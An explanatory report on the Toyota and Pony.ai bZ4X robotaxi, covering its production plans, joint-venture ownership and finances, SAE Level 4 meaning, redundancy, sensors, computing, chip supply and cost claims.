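# The Toyota and Pony.ai bZ4X robotaxi: production, technology, permits and economics

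## What Toyota and Pony.ai announced in February 2026

On 9 February 2026 the Chinese self-driving company Pony.ai announced that the first mass-produced bZ4X robotaxi had come off a production line in Guangzhou, in southern China. A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi that passengers hail through an app. This one is an electric Toyota SUV fitted with Pony.ai's driving system. Pony.ai developed it with two Toyota companies, Toyota Motor China and GAC Toyota, and builds it with GAC Toyota in GAC Toyota's factory.

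Pony.ai (2026) announced in *Pony.ai and Toyota Advance Robotaxi Commercialization with Mass-Produced bZ4X Robotaxis* that the partners planned to build more than 1,000 bZ4X robotaxis in 2026 and gradually bring them into commercial service in China's Tier 1 cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen). Pony.ai also wanted its whole robotaxi fleet, including other models, to exceed 3,000 vehicles by the end of the year.

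### One car and two plans

Of these, only the car existed. The 1,000 was a production plan for that one model, while the 3,000 was a target for a fleet that already included other models, so Pony.ai could meet either number and miss the other. The company had 961 robotaxis on 23 November 2025, according to its third-quarter results, *PONY AI Inc. Realized Gen-7 Robotaxi city-wide UE Breakeven* (Pony.ai, 2025). To pass 3,000 from there, it needed about 2,040 more, plus replacements for any it retired. A full 1,000 from the Toyota line would have covered roughly half of the increase.

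Both numbers predate February. The goal of 3,000 was already in those November results, and Caixin's *Pony AI Plans to Triple Robotaxi Fleet to 3,000 by 2026* (2025) covered it two days later. The three partners were already planning a first phase of about 1,000 cars for the Chinese market at the Beijing motor show in April 2024, according to the car website Smart Auto Club. The new development in February was that one car had come off the production line. Pony.ai wrote in the same announcement that the collaboration showed a clear path from limited trials to large-scale mass production, but that was still mostly a hope.

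Pony.ai's expected fleet of 3,000 vehicles is best read as a prediction that carries risk. The company later raised the figure to 3,500, which it gave in its November 2026 results announcement to the Hong Kong stock exchange, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony.ai, 2026). The announcement lists expected fleet size among the company's "forward-looking statements", the term in US securities law for such predictions, and Pony.ai took on no general duty to update them. Listed companies routinely use this kind of wording, so it isn't a sign that Pony.ai privately doubted the figure.

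Much of the press coverage mixed what had happened with what was planned. Vimal (2026), in *Pony.ai and Toyota start mass production of bZ4X robotaxi in China*, wrote that the companies "have begun mass production". That is fair if "mass production" refers to the method, since the partners designed this car to be built on a factory line, and the usual alternative is to convert a finished car. But the phrase doesn't indicate how many cars were built. IAA Mobility's *Toyota and Pony.ai Launch Mass Production of the bZ4X Robotaxi* (2026) reported that the "first units" had left the line, but Pony.ai had announced one. Monika, in *First mass-produced Bozhi 4X Robotaxi rolls off line*, wrote of a fleet of "thousands" of these cars by 2026. This is probably a translation error, as the English text at Smart Auto Club has the awkward phrase "1,000-scale", which could easily become "thousands".

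The bZ4X still had to go through tests on public roads when Engadget's *Toyota and Pony.ai start mass producing robotaxis for China* called the first car "ready to be deployed". Passengers in Guangzhou could not hail one until 16 November, a little over nine months later.

The wording of the plan also shifted from producing cars to deploying them. In February the partners planned to *produce* more than 1,000. Jiemian's *Pony.ai rolls out first mass-produced Bozhi 4X robotaxi with Toyota partners* said they would *deploy* about 1,000 in 2026, and Gasgoo's *Pony.ai, Toyota's Mass-Produced Robotaxi Rollout Marks Dawn of Large-Scale Commercialization* said the joint venture they had agreed to form in 2023 would deploy 1,000. By late April, Pony.ai's own *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* also referred to deploying 1,000 that year, without the "more than". A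 finished car may wait months for tests and permits before it carries anyone, so the number of bZ4X robotaxis built by the end of 2026 could far exceed the number in service then. Anyone checking the plan has to decide first which of the two to count.

### The companies and the car

James Peng and Tiancheng Lou founded Pony.ai in 2016 after working on software at the Chinese internet company Baidu. Pony.ai develops self-driving systems for taxis and trucks and runs its own robotaxi service, but depends on established carmakers for its vehicles. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong.

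Toyota Motor China (in full, Toyota Motor (China) Investment) is Toyota's own company in China. GAC Toyota is a carmaker that Toyota owns together with Guangzhou Automobile Group (GAC), a state-owned Chinese manufacturer. GAC Toyota is a separate company from the 2023 joint venture. GAC also works with Pony.ai on a different robotaxi, in which Toyota has no part.

The standard bZ4X is an electric SUV that dealers sell to private buyers. It is about 4.7 metres long, and the single-motor version produces up to 163 kilowatts (219 horsepower), according to Self Driving Cars 360's *Pony.ai and GAC Toyota debut mass-produced robotaxi based on Toyota’s bZ4X EV*. In China, GAC Toyota calls it the Bozhi 4X, so reports of a "Bozhi 4X robotaxi", or in some poor translations a "Platinum 4X", refer to the bZ4X robotaxi.

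The robotaxi version is one of three cars that carry Pony.ai's seventh-generation self-driving system (Gen-7). Pony.ai showed all three at the Shanghai motor show in April 2025 (China Daily, *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai*, 2025). The other two are the ARCFOX Alpha T5, from Beijing Automotive Industry Corporation (BAIC), and the second-generation Aion V, from GAC (Awan, *Pony.ai and Toyota begin mass production of bZ4X robotaxi*, 2026).

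Those two entered commercial service first, in November 2025, with no driver on board, in Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Beijing. Pony.ai was by then also running a driverless commercial service in Shanghai with other vehicles, which gave it coverage of all four Tier 1 cities, as Pony.ai (2025) reported in *PONY AI Inc. Kicks Off Fully-Driverless Commercial Services for Gen-7 Robotaxis*. The Toyota was therefore due to join a working service, using a driving system that had already carried paying passengers in other vehicles for three months.

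The Toyota line was also at its first car when the other two Gen-7 models together numbered in the hundreds. Pony.ai counted 961 robotaxis in late November 2025, of which 667 were Gen-7 cars. No production bZ4X existed yet, so nearly all of those 667 must have come from BAIC and GAC.

In the February announcement, Pony.ai repeated its claim from the Shanghai show that it had cut the bill of materials for its driving kit by 70% from the previous generation. The kit is the sensors, computers and related hardware that turn a base car into a self-driving one, and its bill of materials is the total cost of those parts, excluding assembly and development. Pony.ai didn't give a price for either the old kit or the new one in February, so the 70% figure isn't enough to work out what a bZ4X robotaxi costs.

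### What "Level 4" means

Pony.ai and Toyota describe the car as Level 4. The term comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), separates the levels by who or what drives, and who or what responds when driving can't continue as normal.

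In a motorway traffic jam, many new cars can keep their distance from the car ahead and stay in their lane. This is Level 2, a form of driver assistance. *LEVELS OF AUTOMATION*, from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US carmakers' trade association, uses the same example and says the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take control at any moment.

In the same jam, a Level 3 system does all of the driving, so the driver can stop watching the road. If the lorry has shed its load across the lanes and the system can't find a way through, it alerts the driver to take over. Under an earlier edition of SAE International's standard (2016), the system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. The driver has to be awake, in the driver's seat and able to respond.

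A Level 4 system can't rely on a person to take over. It has to deal with the blocked road itself, and if it can't safely continue, it must bring the car to a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. Taxis need this because a passenger in the back seat may be asleep or unable to drive, and so can't be the backup. A Level 3 robotaxi would need an employee at the wheel.

A Level 4 system is designed to work only on certain roads, in certain areas and weather, and at certain times, which engineers call its operational design domain. Only Level 5 has no such limits. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for motorway jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The standards body ANSI (2018) lists geography, traffic, speed and type of road among the possible restrictions.

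The Level 4 label doesn't specify the conditions in which a vehicle can drive itself. It can apply both to a shuttle that circles one business park at walking pace on dry days and to a taxi that crosses a city of many millions at night in the rain. The companies place the bZ4X towards the harder end of this range. Monika (2026), in *Pony.ai, Toyota launch public L4 service with Gen-7 bZ4X Robotaxi in Guangzhou*, reports their claim that it copes with heavy rain, darkness and congestion. Judging that claim requires a detailed description of the car's operational design domain.

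SAE International bases its levels on the role that designers intend for the system, not on its safety or actual performance, so a badly made Level 4 car is still Level 4. When Pony.ai and Toyota use the term, they are telling the public what they built the car to do, and only its record on the road can show how well it does that.

### Main dates

- **2019:** Pony.ai and Toyota begin working together.
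- **4 August 2023:** Pony.ai, Toyota Motor China and GAC Toyota sign their joint venture agreement.
- **23 April 2025:** Pony.ai unveils the three Gen-7 models in Shanghai.
- **5 November 2025:** Pony.ai launches commercial service with the BAIC and GAC models, a date that Monika gives in *Pony.ai's Gen-7 Robotaxi fleet goes into operation in Guangzhou, Shenzhen*.
- **9 February 2026:** The first production bZ4X robotaxi comes off the line in Guangzhou.
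- **16 November 2026:** Pony.ai and Toyota open the bZ4X service to the public in Guangzhou.

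## How the partners divide the work and the money

Toyota has three ties to Pony.ai: it owns shares in the company, co-owns a joint venture meant to hold the robotaxis, and part-owns GAC Toyota, which builds them. These ties formed one at a time, starting with test cars.

### From test cars to a joint venture

In 2019 the two companies began testing Pony.ai's driving system in cars from Lexus, Toyota's luxury brand. Toyota bought into Pony.ai in February 2020. Dai, in *Toyota invests US$400 million in Pony.ai*, reported that Toyota supplied $400 million of a $462 million funding round that valued the start-up at $3 billion. The companies' next shared vehicle was the Sienna, a Toyota minivan. It became Pony.ai's sixth-generation robotaxi and has carried members of the public since July 2023, according to Pony.ai's annual report to US regulators, also published in Hong Kong as *Overseas Regulatory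 Announcement* (2026).

On 4 August 2023 Pony.ai, Toyota Motor China and GAC Toyota signed a joint venture agreement. They announced on Business Wire that they would set up the company that year and expected to invest more than RMB 1 billion (about $139 million) in it. The company was founded some months late. Pony.ai's web page *Robotaxi* gives its name as Zhuifeng Intelligent Technology (Guangzhou) and its founding date as 26 April 2024. MarkLines' *JV among GAC Toyota, Toyota China, and Pony.ai established* gives the date as 1 May and the registered capital as RMB 798 million. Registered capital is the amount a Chinese company's owners commit to pay in, so the rest of the planned RMB 1 billion would have to come from elsewhere, such as loans.

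Pony.ai's Hong Kong *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records three payments for half of a joint venture, with $1.6 million paid in May 2024, $2.6 million that September and a final $52.5 million in September 2025. The note doesn't name the venture, but it must be Zhuifeng, because the dates fit and the total of $56.7 million is about RMB 400 million, half the registered capital. The first car came off the line two and a half years after the partners signed, and more than nine-tenths of Pony.ai's money arrived about five months before it. The partners probably held that money back until production was close.

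### Who owns what

A Pony.ai subsidiary holds 50% of Zhuifeng. In *Overseas Regulatory Announcement*, Pony.ai describes the other 50% as belonging to "Toyota and GTMC together" (GTMC is GAC Toyota) but doesn't say how those two divide it. GAC has an indirect interest in the venture through its share of GAC Toyota, although GAC's own Aion V competes with the bZ4X.

Ownership is split evenly, so neither side can outvote the other on shares alone. Pony.ai tells its investors that it has significant influence over the venture but not control. It therefore reports its share of the venture's profit or loss but leaves the venture's assets and debts out of its accounts.

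Toyota Motor Corporation, the Japanese parent, holds about 42.5 million shares in Pony.ai. *Annual Report 2025* puts this at 12.05% of the Class A shares at the end of 2025, but it was only 9.8% of all shares and 3.6% of the votes. The difference comes from the founders' Class B shares, which carry ten votes each on most matters. Tiancheng Lou has 18.1% of the votes and James Peng has 51.6%, so Toyota can't block an ordinary decision that Peng supports. The 9.8% and 3.6% are based on a form that Toyota filed in February 2025, so they would not reflect any later sale that Toyota had not yet reported.

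Takeo Hamada, a Toyota executive, has been a non-executive director of Pony.ai since October 2023, two months after the joint venture agreement. He joined Toyota in 1991 and has been executive vice president of Toyota Motor China, another partner in the venture, since January 2022. He was still one of Pony.ai's seven directors in November 2026, when the company published *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*. His biography in the annual report includes nothing about whether Toyota has a contractual right to the seat.

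### What the venture buys and earns

Pony.ai describes Zhuifeng as a fleet company, meaning one that owns vehicles for another company to run. Under the terms in *Overseas Regulatory Announcement*, Toyota supplies the venture with Toyota-branded electric cars that carry Pony.ai's driving system. The venture leases them to Pony.ai, which puts them on its ride-hailing app and pays the venture a fee based on factors including the number of cars and the technology in them. Any profit goes to the venture's owners in proportion to the capital they have paid in.

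Pony.ai therefore leases cars from a company it half owns. For example, if a car costs the venture RMB 80 a day to own and Pony.ai leases it for RMB 100, the venture makes a profit of RMB 20. If both sides have paid in their full capital, each gets RMB 10 of that profit. Pony.ai has also put up half of the capital that buys the cars. The venture spares Pony.ai much of the cost of a fleet, but less than it would save if an outside partner paid for everything.

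The published terms don't show which partner gets the better deal, because they omit the price the venture pays for each car, the rent, and who pays Pony.ai for the driving kit. The Toyota side gains from a higher car price as the supplier, but loses half of that gain as a co-owner of the venture. Pony.ai gains from a lower rent, but half of any saving comes out of its own share of the venture's profit.

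Very little money had moved by the end of 2025. Zhuifeng bought $1.1 million of engineering services from Pony.ai that year and seems to have still owed nearly all of it at the year's end. Toyota Motor Corporation bought $75,000 worth. Together they supplied a little over 1% of Pony.ai's $90 million revenue. Pony.ai carried its stakes in the venture and an investment fund at a combined $68.2 million, almost exactly what it had paid for them, so the venture had probably made neither a large profit nor a large loss. Pony.ai listed no lease payments to the venture among its material dealings with related companies, as expected before the first production car.

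It is less clear who is buying the 1,000 cars planned for 2026. Pony.ai wrote in both annual reports in April, "We have secured 1,000 bZ4X vehicles this year," which sounds like a firm order by Pony.ai. But under the venture's terms the cars should belong to Zhuifeng, and Pony.ai reported no capital commitments (large purchases already contracted) at the end of 2025. Pony.ai may have signed a contract after that, the venture may be the buyer, or "secured" may mean something looser than an order. In the US report, Pony.ai still described leasing cars from fleet owners as an "upcoming" model and wrote that it served passengers entirely with cars it owned.

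### Who does which job

The partners first have to decide together what the base car must be able to do, because the driving computer sends electronic commands to the steering and brakes, and the carmaker has to build a car that accepts them. Pony.ai describes all three Gen-7 models as co-developed, but hasn't said which company set which requirements for the bZ4X.

GAC Toyota provides the electric car, including Toyota's backup systems for automated driving. Pony.ai provides what it calls the Virtual Driver, which covers the software, the sensors and the computer that runs them. It designs the computer itself and buys most other hardware from suppliers. GAC Toyota also handles assembly, since Pony.ai has no factory.

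The venture is supposed to own each finished car, and Pony.ai is supposed to run it. Pony.ai's role includes taking bookings, choosing where the cars operate, and employing remote staff who give them guidance when a road is closed or badly congested. Pony.ai had 481 operations staff at the end of 2025, more than a quarter of its workforce. Passengers book through its PonyPilot app or through larger Chinese apps such as Amap and WeChat. When passengers book through another company's app, that company collects the fare, passes it on and later deducts a fee for finding the customer.

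Pony.ai wrote in *Annual Report 2025* that it draws on its carmakers' after-sales networks for repairs, maintenance and charging. Toyota dealers likely service the bZ4X robotaxi, since they already have the parts and trained mechanics, but this is unconfirmed. Pony.ai was describing its carmakers in general, and when it discussed them individually, it credited BAIC and GAC with after-sales networks and Toyota with its "platform and manufacturing expertise". Dealers' mechanics could handle tyres and brakes as on any bZ4X, but a faulty laser sensor would presumably need Pony.ai or its supplier.

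Payment for this work may also go through the venture. In the general leasing model that Pony.ai plans, the fleet's owner is responsible for maintenance, and Pony.ai pays it a maintenance fee on top of the rent. If Zhuifeng follows that model, it would arrange the servicing. The published terms don't cover cleaning, although someone has to clean the taxis and there is no driver on board to notice a mess.

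### What each side gains and risks

Pony.ai gets a car that it could not have engineered or built alone, from a manufacturer with long experience of mass-producing cars to a consistent quality. It also gets a partner that pays for half of the fleet company.

The drawback is that Pony.ai has to wait for Toyota's factory, as it did for the first car. A delay at GAC Toyota would slow the growth of the fleet but not stop it, because Pony.ai also has BAIC and GAC models. It is developing another Gen-7 car with SAIC, a carmaker based in Shanghai, and Pony.ai's largest supplier accounted for only 9.3% of its purchases in 2025.

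The schedule is also hard for outsiders to follow. In August 2026 Pony.ai wrote in *Pony.ai Reports Record Growth in Paid Robotaxi Services* that the Toyota model had "entered service" in China's Tier 1 cities, but the public service in Guangzhou opened three months later. The August statement may still be accurate, because cars can be in service for tests or invited riders before the public can hail them.

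If the rent follows the terms Pony.ai has published, Pony.ai carries most of the risk that the cars will go without passengers, because it owes a fee based on the number of cars whether or not they are in use. The terms also include the words "among others", so the fee could also vary with fares. That would shift some of the risk to the venture, and so to Toyota.

The rules on inventions pose a further risk to Pony.ai. Anything new the parties develop from technology they already owned becomes the joint property of the venture, and each party and its affiliates may use it without paying royalties. Read broadly, this could cover improvements to Pony.ai's driving system, its most valuable asset. The full contract is presumably narrower than Pony.ai's one-sentence summary, but even on a narrow reading, Toyota gets rights to some of what the partners develop.

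Toyota also gains a customer for 1,000 electric cars and experience of how they hold up in taxi work, without needing a self-driving system of its own. It owns shares in Pony.ai, so it profits if the company does well. At the HK$139 price of Pony.ai's Hong Kong share sale in November 2025, Toyota's stake was worth about HK$5.9 billion, or roughly $760 million.

But the same ties concentrate Toyota's losses if Pony.ai does badly. Toyota would lose money on its shares, its factory partner would lose orders, and the venture would own a fleet of specialised cars with no obvious alternative operator. A serious crash could also damage Toyota's reputation, because the car would carry its badge whichever company's software was driving. That risk is probably larger than the financial one, since the Toyota side's half of the venture's registered capital is about RMB 400 million, which is small for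 a carmaker of Toyota's size.

### Toyota's arrangement with Waymo

Toyota is supplying, or preparing to supply, much the same electric SUV to two self-driving developers, Pony.ai and Waymo. Waymo, the American robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, planned in autumn 2026 to use a factory-built Toyota bZ, the bZ4X under its newer American name. Waymo is also testing in Japan.

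Toyota's arrangements with Pony.ai and Waymo both combine a Toyota car with another company's driving system. Pony.ai's filings show who is meant to own its Toyota cars and how it pays for them. A closer comparison would require similar information about whether Waymo will buy its cars outright, lease them or share ownership with Toyota, but there is no comparable account. Waymo's plan to use a Toyota car also does not show how many it will order.

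The Waymo plan makes Pony.ai's link with Toyota a weaker advantage than the shareholding and board seat might suggest. Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026), an analysis of Pony.ai's third-quarter results, makes the same point about the whole industry: Pony.ai can't keep carmakers' production capacity to itself, and its Chinese rival WeRide is courting ride-hailing platforms and fleet partners with a similar model. The published terms of the joint venture don't require either Toyota or Pony.ai to work only with the other.

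## The car, its sensors and its computers

Toyota contributes a base car that can still steer and brake after a part fails. A robotaxi needs this because it has no driver to act as the backup. In an ordinary bZ4X, the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort if the steering's assist motor fails, and can still slow the car by pressing hard on the pedal if the brake booster fails.

### What changes in the base car

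Like most new cars, the standard bZ4X accepts electronic commands to steer and brake in a few situations, such as an emergency stop or a drift out of its lane. A robotaxi must accept them throughout every trip, for everything from a gentle slowdown to a hard stop and from a slight steering correction to a U-turn.

If a car can brake only by electronic command, one failed controller must not stop it from braking. Engineers usually fit a second brake controller that can build up pressure by itself, and a steering motor with two separate sets of windings and electronics. They also duplicate the data links between the computer and the car, and the power supply, because a dead battery could otherwise disable both brake controllers.

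Few details are available about the bZ4X robotaxi's backup systems. In November 2026 Monika reported that the car has a control system with backups, which Toyota designed for Level 4. 陈 (2026), in *小马智行与丰田量产Robotaxi广州接单 L4自动驾驶加速运营落地*, also credits Toyota with the work on safety backups. Pony.ai says all its Gen-7 cars have backup sensors, computing, power and actuators, the devices that work the brakes and steering. If the main power system fails, a backup keeps the driving computer running.

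The Gen-7 system has 20 backup designs and more than 1,000 fault checks, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu's *小马智行发布第七代自动驾驶系统* (2025), which doesn't list them. In *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*, Pony.ai lists backups for steering, braking, communications, power, computing and sensors in an electric light truck it unveiled in April 2026. The truck shares its driving technology with the Gen-7 robotaxis, so the bZ4X probably has backups in the same six areas. But the truck's chassis comes from the battery maker CATL, so the list doesn't show how Toyota built the bZ4X's brakes.

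Other changes let passengers unlock the car by Bluetooth, set the air conditioning before they get in, stream music and talk to a voice assistant. A screen shows the route and the fare.

### How the car should cope with a failed brake controller

In a typical design, the main brake controller sends a short message many times a second to confirm that it is working. If several messages in a row fail to arrive, a backup controller with its own power supply takes over. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second, so if the switch took a fifth of a second, the car would travel just under 3 metres before it could brake again. These details come from general engineering, though Pony.ai's 1,000 checks presumably include something similar.

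Pony.ai says that after a fault, its cars switch from normal mode to a "degraded safe mode" and drive to a safe place. If a more serious fault rules that out, the car enters a minimal risk condition, which means at least stopping in its lane without hitting anything. Both fallback modes run on hardware that is physically separate from the main system and has its own sensors and computers.

If the main brake controller fails, the taxi is left with only its backup, so it should end the trip early. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it would stop from 50 km/h in about 32 metres and a little under five seconds.

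Engineers call a car that can do this "fail-operational", because it keeps its core driving functions long enough after a failure to pull over. A driver-assistance system, by contrast, can switch off and leave the driver in charge. Tiancheng Lou has called for fail-operational design to become a universal standard for Level 4. Stopping in lane is a much weaker fallback than pulling over. A stationary car mostly annoys other drivers on a quiet street, but it is a hazard on an expressway.

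A count of 20 backups is also a poor measure of safety, because a backup helps only if it doesn't fail together with the main part. Suppose two brake controllers each fail once in 100,000 hours (an invented figure), and the car needs 36 seconds to reach a safe stop after losing the main one. If the failures are unrelated, the car loses both controllers within those 36 seconds about once in a trillion hours. But if just 1% of the main controller's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, such as a shared software bug, the car loses both once in 10 million hours, which is 100,000 times as often. Outsiders could judge this risk only if Toyota and Pony.ai published how separate the paired parts are.

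### The 34 sensors

The Gen-7 kit has 34 sensors of six types. *Pony.ai unveils seventh-generation Robotaxis at AUTO SHANGHAI 2025* (Gabriella, 2025) lists how many there are of each type. The counts in this table are Pony.ai's, while the strengths and weaknesses are mostly general engineering knowledge.

| Sensor | Number | What it measures | Where it falls short | What covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
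| Lidar | 9 | Distance and shape, from the time laser pulses take to return | Rain, fog and spray scatter the pulses; no colour | Radar in bad weather, cameras for colour |
| Camera | 14 | Colour and fine detail, including signs and traffic lights | Darkness, glare, a wet or dirty lens | Lidar and radar |
| Radar | 4 | Distance and speed, from reflected radio waves | Coarse detail; weak echoes from people | Lidar and cameras |
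| Microphone | 4 | Sound, probably sirens above all | Wind, rain and traffic noise | Cameras, for flashing lights |
| Water sensor | 2 | Probably the depth of water around the car | Works only once the car is in the water | Cameras and lidar, for puddles ahead |
| Collision sensor | 1 | Contact with another object | Registers a crash only as it happens | All the sensors that help to avoid one |

Pony.ai calls the water sensors "wade sensors", so they probably detect flooding on the road rather than rainfall. It describes the collision sensor as a "suite", so that item may consist of several parts. The count of 34 sensors excludes the satellite receiver and the motion sensors that help the car work out its position.

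The lidars are on the roof and sides, and the cameras point in every direction. The radars are at the front, the back and the two rear corners, so the car relies mainly on lidar and cameras to cover its front corners, unless the front radar has an unusually wide view.

The total overstates the increase from the previous generation. IoT World Today's *Pony.ai Debuts Latest Autonomous Vehicle System* (2022) lists 23 sensors for the older system, made up of seven lidars, 11 cameras and five radars. Counted the same way, without microphones, water sensors and the collision sensor, the new system has 27. Pony.ai's web page, *Robotaxi*, lists only three radars for the older car, for a total of 21 sensors, perhaps because the design changed after its launch.

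Pony.ai also claims that the sensors can detect objects up to 650 metres away. China Daily reported that this holds "even in rain, snow, or fog", which can't be right for dense fog. Pony.ai says its radars have a range of up to 300 metres, so the 650 metres must come from lidar or cameras, which depend on light that fog scatters. A city taxi rarely needs to see that far, since it would take 39 seconds to cover 650 metres at 60 km/h.

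### A pedestrian at night in heavy rain

If a person in a dark coat steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a taxi travelling at 40 km/h, the taxi has about two seconds to detect them and still stop in time. This assumes that the system takes half a second to react and then brakes firmly on the wet road, at 5 metres per second squared. The car then needs about 18 metres to stop, including the distance covered while it reacts.

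These conditions are hardest for the cameras because the coat reflects little light, headlights glare off the wet road, and drops on a lens blur the image. Waymo (2026) acknowledges that raindrops and grime can impair ordinary car cameras, and it uses cleaning systems, lidar and radar to compensate on its own cars. Pony.ai has also developed a cleaning system for the Gen-7 sensors, which can clear the lens but doesn't make up for the lack of light.

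Lidar supplies its own light, so it works equally well in the dark. Raindrops reflect some of its pulses, which produces false points in the air and weakens the echo from the person. A wet, dark coat weakens the echo further. At 40 metres, the echo is usually still strong enough to outline something upright and about as tall as a person. Repeated scans then show that it is moving into the road.

Radar works best of the three sensor types in rain, which hardly affects it. It also measures speed directly, but only speed towards or away from the sensor. A pedestrian crossing at a right angle is one of the harder cases for radar because they have almost no speed in that direction. Radar can confuse them with stationary objects nearby, especially beside a parked van, which returns a far stronger echo.

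No single sensor is reliable here, but using all three helps because they fail for different reasons. Software has to combine a blurred image, a noisy outline and a faint echo into a single detection of the pedestrian. The car can also compensate for poor sensing by slowing down. At 20 km/h, it would need only about 6 metres to stop. Whether the bZ4X would detect this pedestrian in time depends on how much rain shortens each sensor's range and how well the software handles the degraded data, which can't be determined from the sensor list alone.

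### The computer

The data from these sensors goes to a computer that Pony.ai designed around four NVIDIA Orin-X chips. Together, the chips can perform 1,016 trillion operations a second (TOPS), according to *Pony.ai unveils Gen-7 Robotaxi at 2025 Hong Kong Auto Expo* (Betty, 2025). That is 254 trillion for each chip.

The operations are mostly the simple multiplications and additions that make up a neural network, and TOPS is a peak rate. Real programs run slower because chips spend time waiting for data from memory. Better software can also get more out of the same chip. Betty reports that Pony.ai's software changes tripled the system's computing efficiency, which no TOPS figure would reflect.

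Some of the 1,016 TOPS is probably held in reserve. Pony.ai's processors check and back up one another, and certain programs can move from the graphics processor to the general-purpose one after an error. If one of the four chips failed, at most 762 TOPS would remain, so the tasks that keep the car safe must need no more than that.

TOPS is also a poor way to rank rival cars. A robotaxi from the Chinese carmaker XPeng has no lidar and uses four XPeng-designed chips with a combined 3,000 TOPS, according to Electrek's *XPeng (XPEV) rolls first mass-produced robotaxi off the line, a China first*. That is three times Pony.ai's figure, but XPeng's car may use some of the extra computing power to calculate distances that Pony.ai's car measures directly. Neither figure measures how well the car drives.

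Huanqiu reported that the new computer is half the size of the previous one and uses half the power. The computer draws on the same battery as the motor, so its power use reduces the taxi's range. Every 100 watts adds up to 2 kilowatt-hours over a 20-hour day, enough to drive about 11 kilometres at a typical rate of consumption. Pony.ai hasn't given a wattage for either computer, so the saving in range could be large or trivial.

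Pony.ai's process for developing its controllers is certified at the strictest of the four grades in the car industry's standard for safe electronics. *Robotaxi*, which announces the certificate, describes smaller controllers with one or two Orin chips, so the certificate may not cover the four-chip computer in the bZ4X.

### One foreign chip supplier

Pony.ai has worked with NVIDIA since 2017, and its planned replacement computer also uses NVIDIA chips. *Pony.ai Announces New Generation Autonomous Driving Compute Platform Built on NVIDIA DRIVE* (2026) describes two linked chips of a newer type, Thor, with a peak of 4,000 trillion operations a second. The gain over the current computer is likely to be smaller than the fourfold increase this figure suggests, because the 4,000 counts operations on four-bit numbers, while chipmakers normally rate the current Orin chips on eight-bit ones. Pony.ai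 didn't give a launch date or name a car that would use the new computer.

Chinese companies are under political pressure to buy Chinese chips, but TechInsights' *2026 Beijing Auto Show* (2026) found that NVIDIA still dominates the top end of the market for self-driving computers. Pony.ai's rival WeRide showed an NVIDIA Thor computer at the show. Pony.ai therefore isn't unusually exposed to a cut in NVIDIA's supply, which would hit WeRide too.

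The risk is that the US government could restrict chip sales. In *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*, Tao and Chi (2026) reported in November that Washington was tightening its rules on advanced chips and that NVIDIA's board had taken direct charge of export compliance, but their article was not about car chips in particular. According to EconoTimes' *Pony.ai Uses Local Chips to Manage AI Training Capacity* (2026), Pony.ai's finance chief, Leo Wang, has described Chinese processors as a way to keep options open if the limits tighten. However, he was talking about training AI in data centres, and he added that these processors were not yet good value.

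Pony.ai says on its website that it is adapting its in-car controllers to other chips. It also warns investors that it may be unable to replace a part with only one or a few suppliers in time, or at all. A new chip would require rewriting and retesting safety-critical software, which could easily take longer than a production plan allows.

A ban on Orin chip sales wouldn't stop cars already on the road, and 1,000 bZ4X robotaxis need only 4,000 of the chips, few enough for Pony.ai to stockpile. Spare parts could be a longer-lasting problem. Pony.ai first used Orin in 2022 and announced its successor four years later, but a car built in 2026 may need replacement computers until 2036.

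### Automotive-grade parts and a ten-year life

Pony.ai says every part of the Gen-7 kit is automotive-grade, meaning its makers built and tested it to the car industry's standards for heat, vibration and long service. Pony.ai's own tests include mechanical shock, vibration, extreme temperatures and water. Durability matters more for a taxi than for a private car, since the electronics are on for most of the day and a breakdown loses fares. Pony.ai's sixth-generation cars already had an automotive-grade computer.

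The car's stated design life is 10 years or 600,000 kilometres. If it ends at whichever comes first, a robotaxi will probably reach the distance limit before it is 10 years old. Averaging 164 kilometres a day would take it to that limit in ten years, and averaging 300 would take it there in about five and a half.

Sources differ on what the lifespan figure covers. Huanqiu applies it to the computer, and China Daily to the whole driving system. Shen (2025) reports James Peng's broader claim that all the vehicle's components can last that long. The narrower versions are safer to rely on because Pony.ai designed the computer, but Toyota designed the car.

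Distance is also an incomplete measure of wear on electronics, which age with hours of use and with each cycle of heating and cooling. Pony.ai gives the life of its light truck as 600,000 kilometres or 20,000 operating hours, which implies an average of 30 km/h. If the robotaxi's parts have the same limit in hours and the car averages 20 km/h in city traffic, they would reach that limit at 400,000 kilometres.

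No Gen-7 car has been in use for anywhere near long enough to test these figures. In November 2026, the oldest had been in commercial service for about a year, so at 300 kilometres a day they would have covered around 110,000 kilometres. The ten years are an engineering target, and Pony.ai won't know until the 2030s whether the cars have met it.

### What the 70% cost cut leaves out

The driving kit's bill of materials fell by 70%, with the cost of the computer down 80% and that of solid-state lidar, a type with few or no moving parts, down 68%, according to Pony.ai's press release for the Gen-7 launch, *Pony AI Inc. unveils seventh-generation Robotaxi lineup, targets mass production from mid-2025* (2025). The kit has more lidars and cameras than before, so the saving must come from cheaper parts. That is plausible because parts that carmakers buy in large numbers generally cost far less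 than specialised ones.

None of the three percentages comes with a starting price, so the cost of the new kit's parts can't be calculated from them. A 70% cut would bring that cost to $30,000 if the old kit's parts cost $100,000, but to $15,000 if they cost $50,000.

The two narrower percentages don't help either, because their effect on the total depends on each part's share of the old kit's cost. If the computer and the solid-state lidars each accounted for a third, everything else must have become 62% cheaper to give a 70% cut overall. If the computer accounted for half and those lidars for three-tenths, everything else became only 48% cheaper.

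The 68% reduction in lidar cost is also ambiguous, since it could refer to one lidar or to all of them. If each lidar costs 68% less but the number rose from seven to nine, total spending on lidar fell by only 59%, assuming for simplicity that all the lidars within a generation cost the same.

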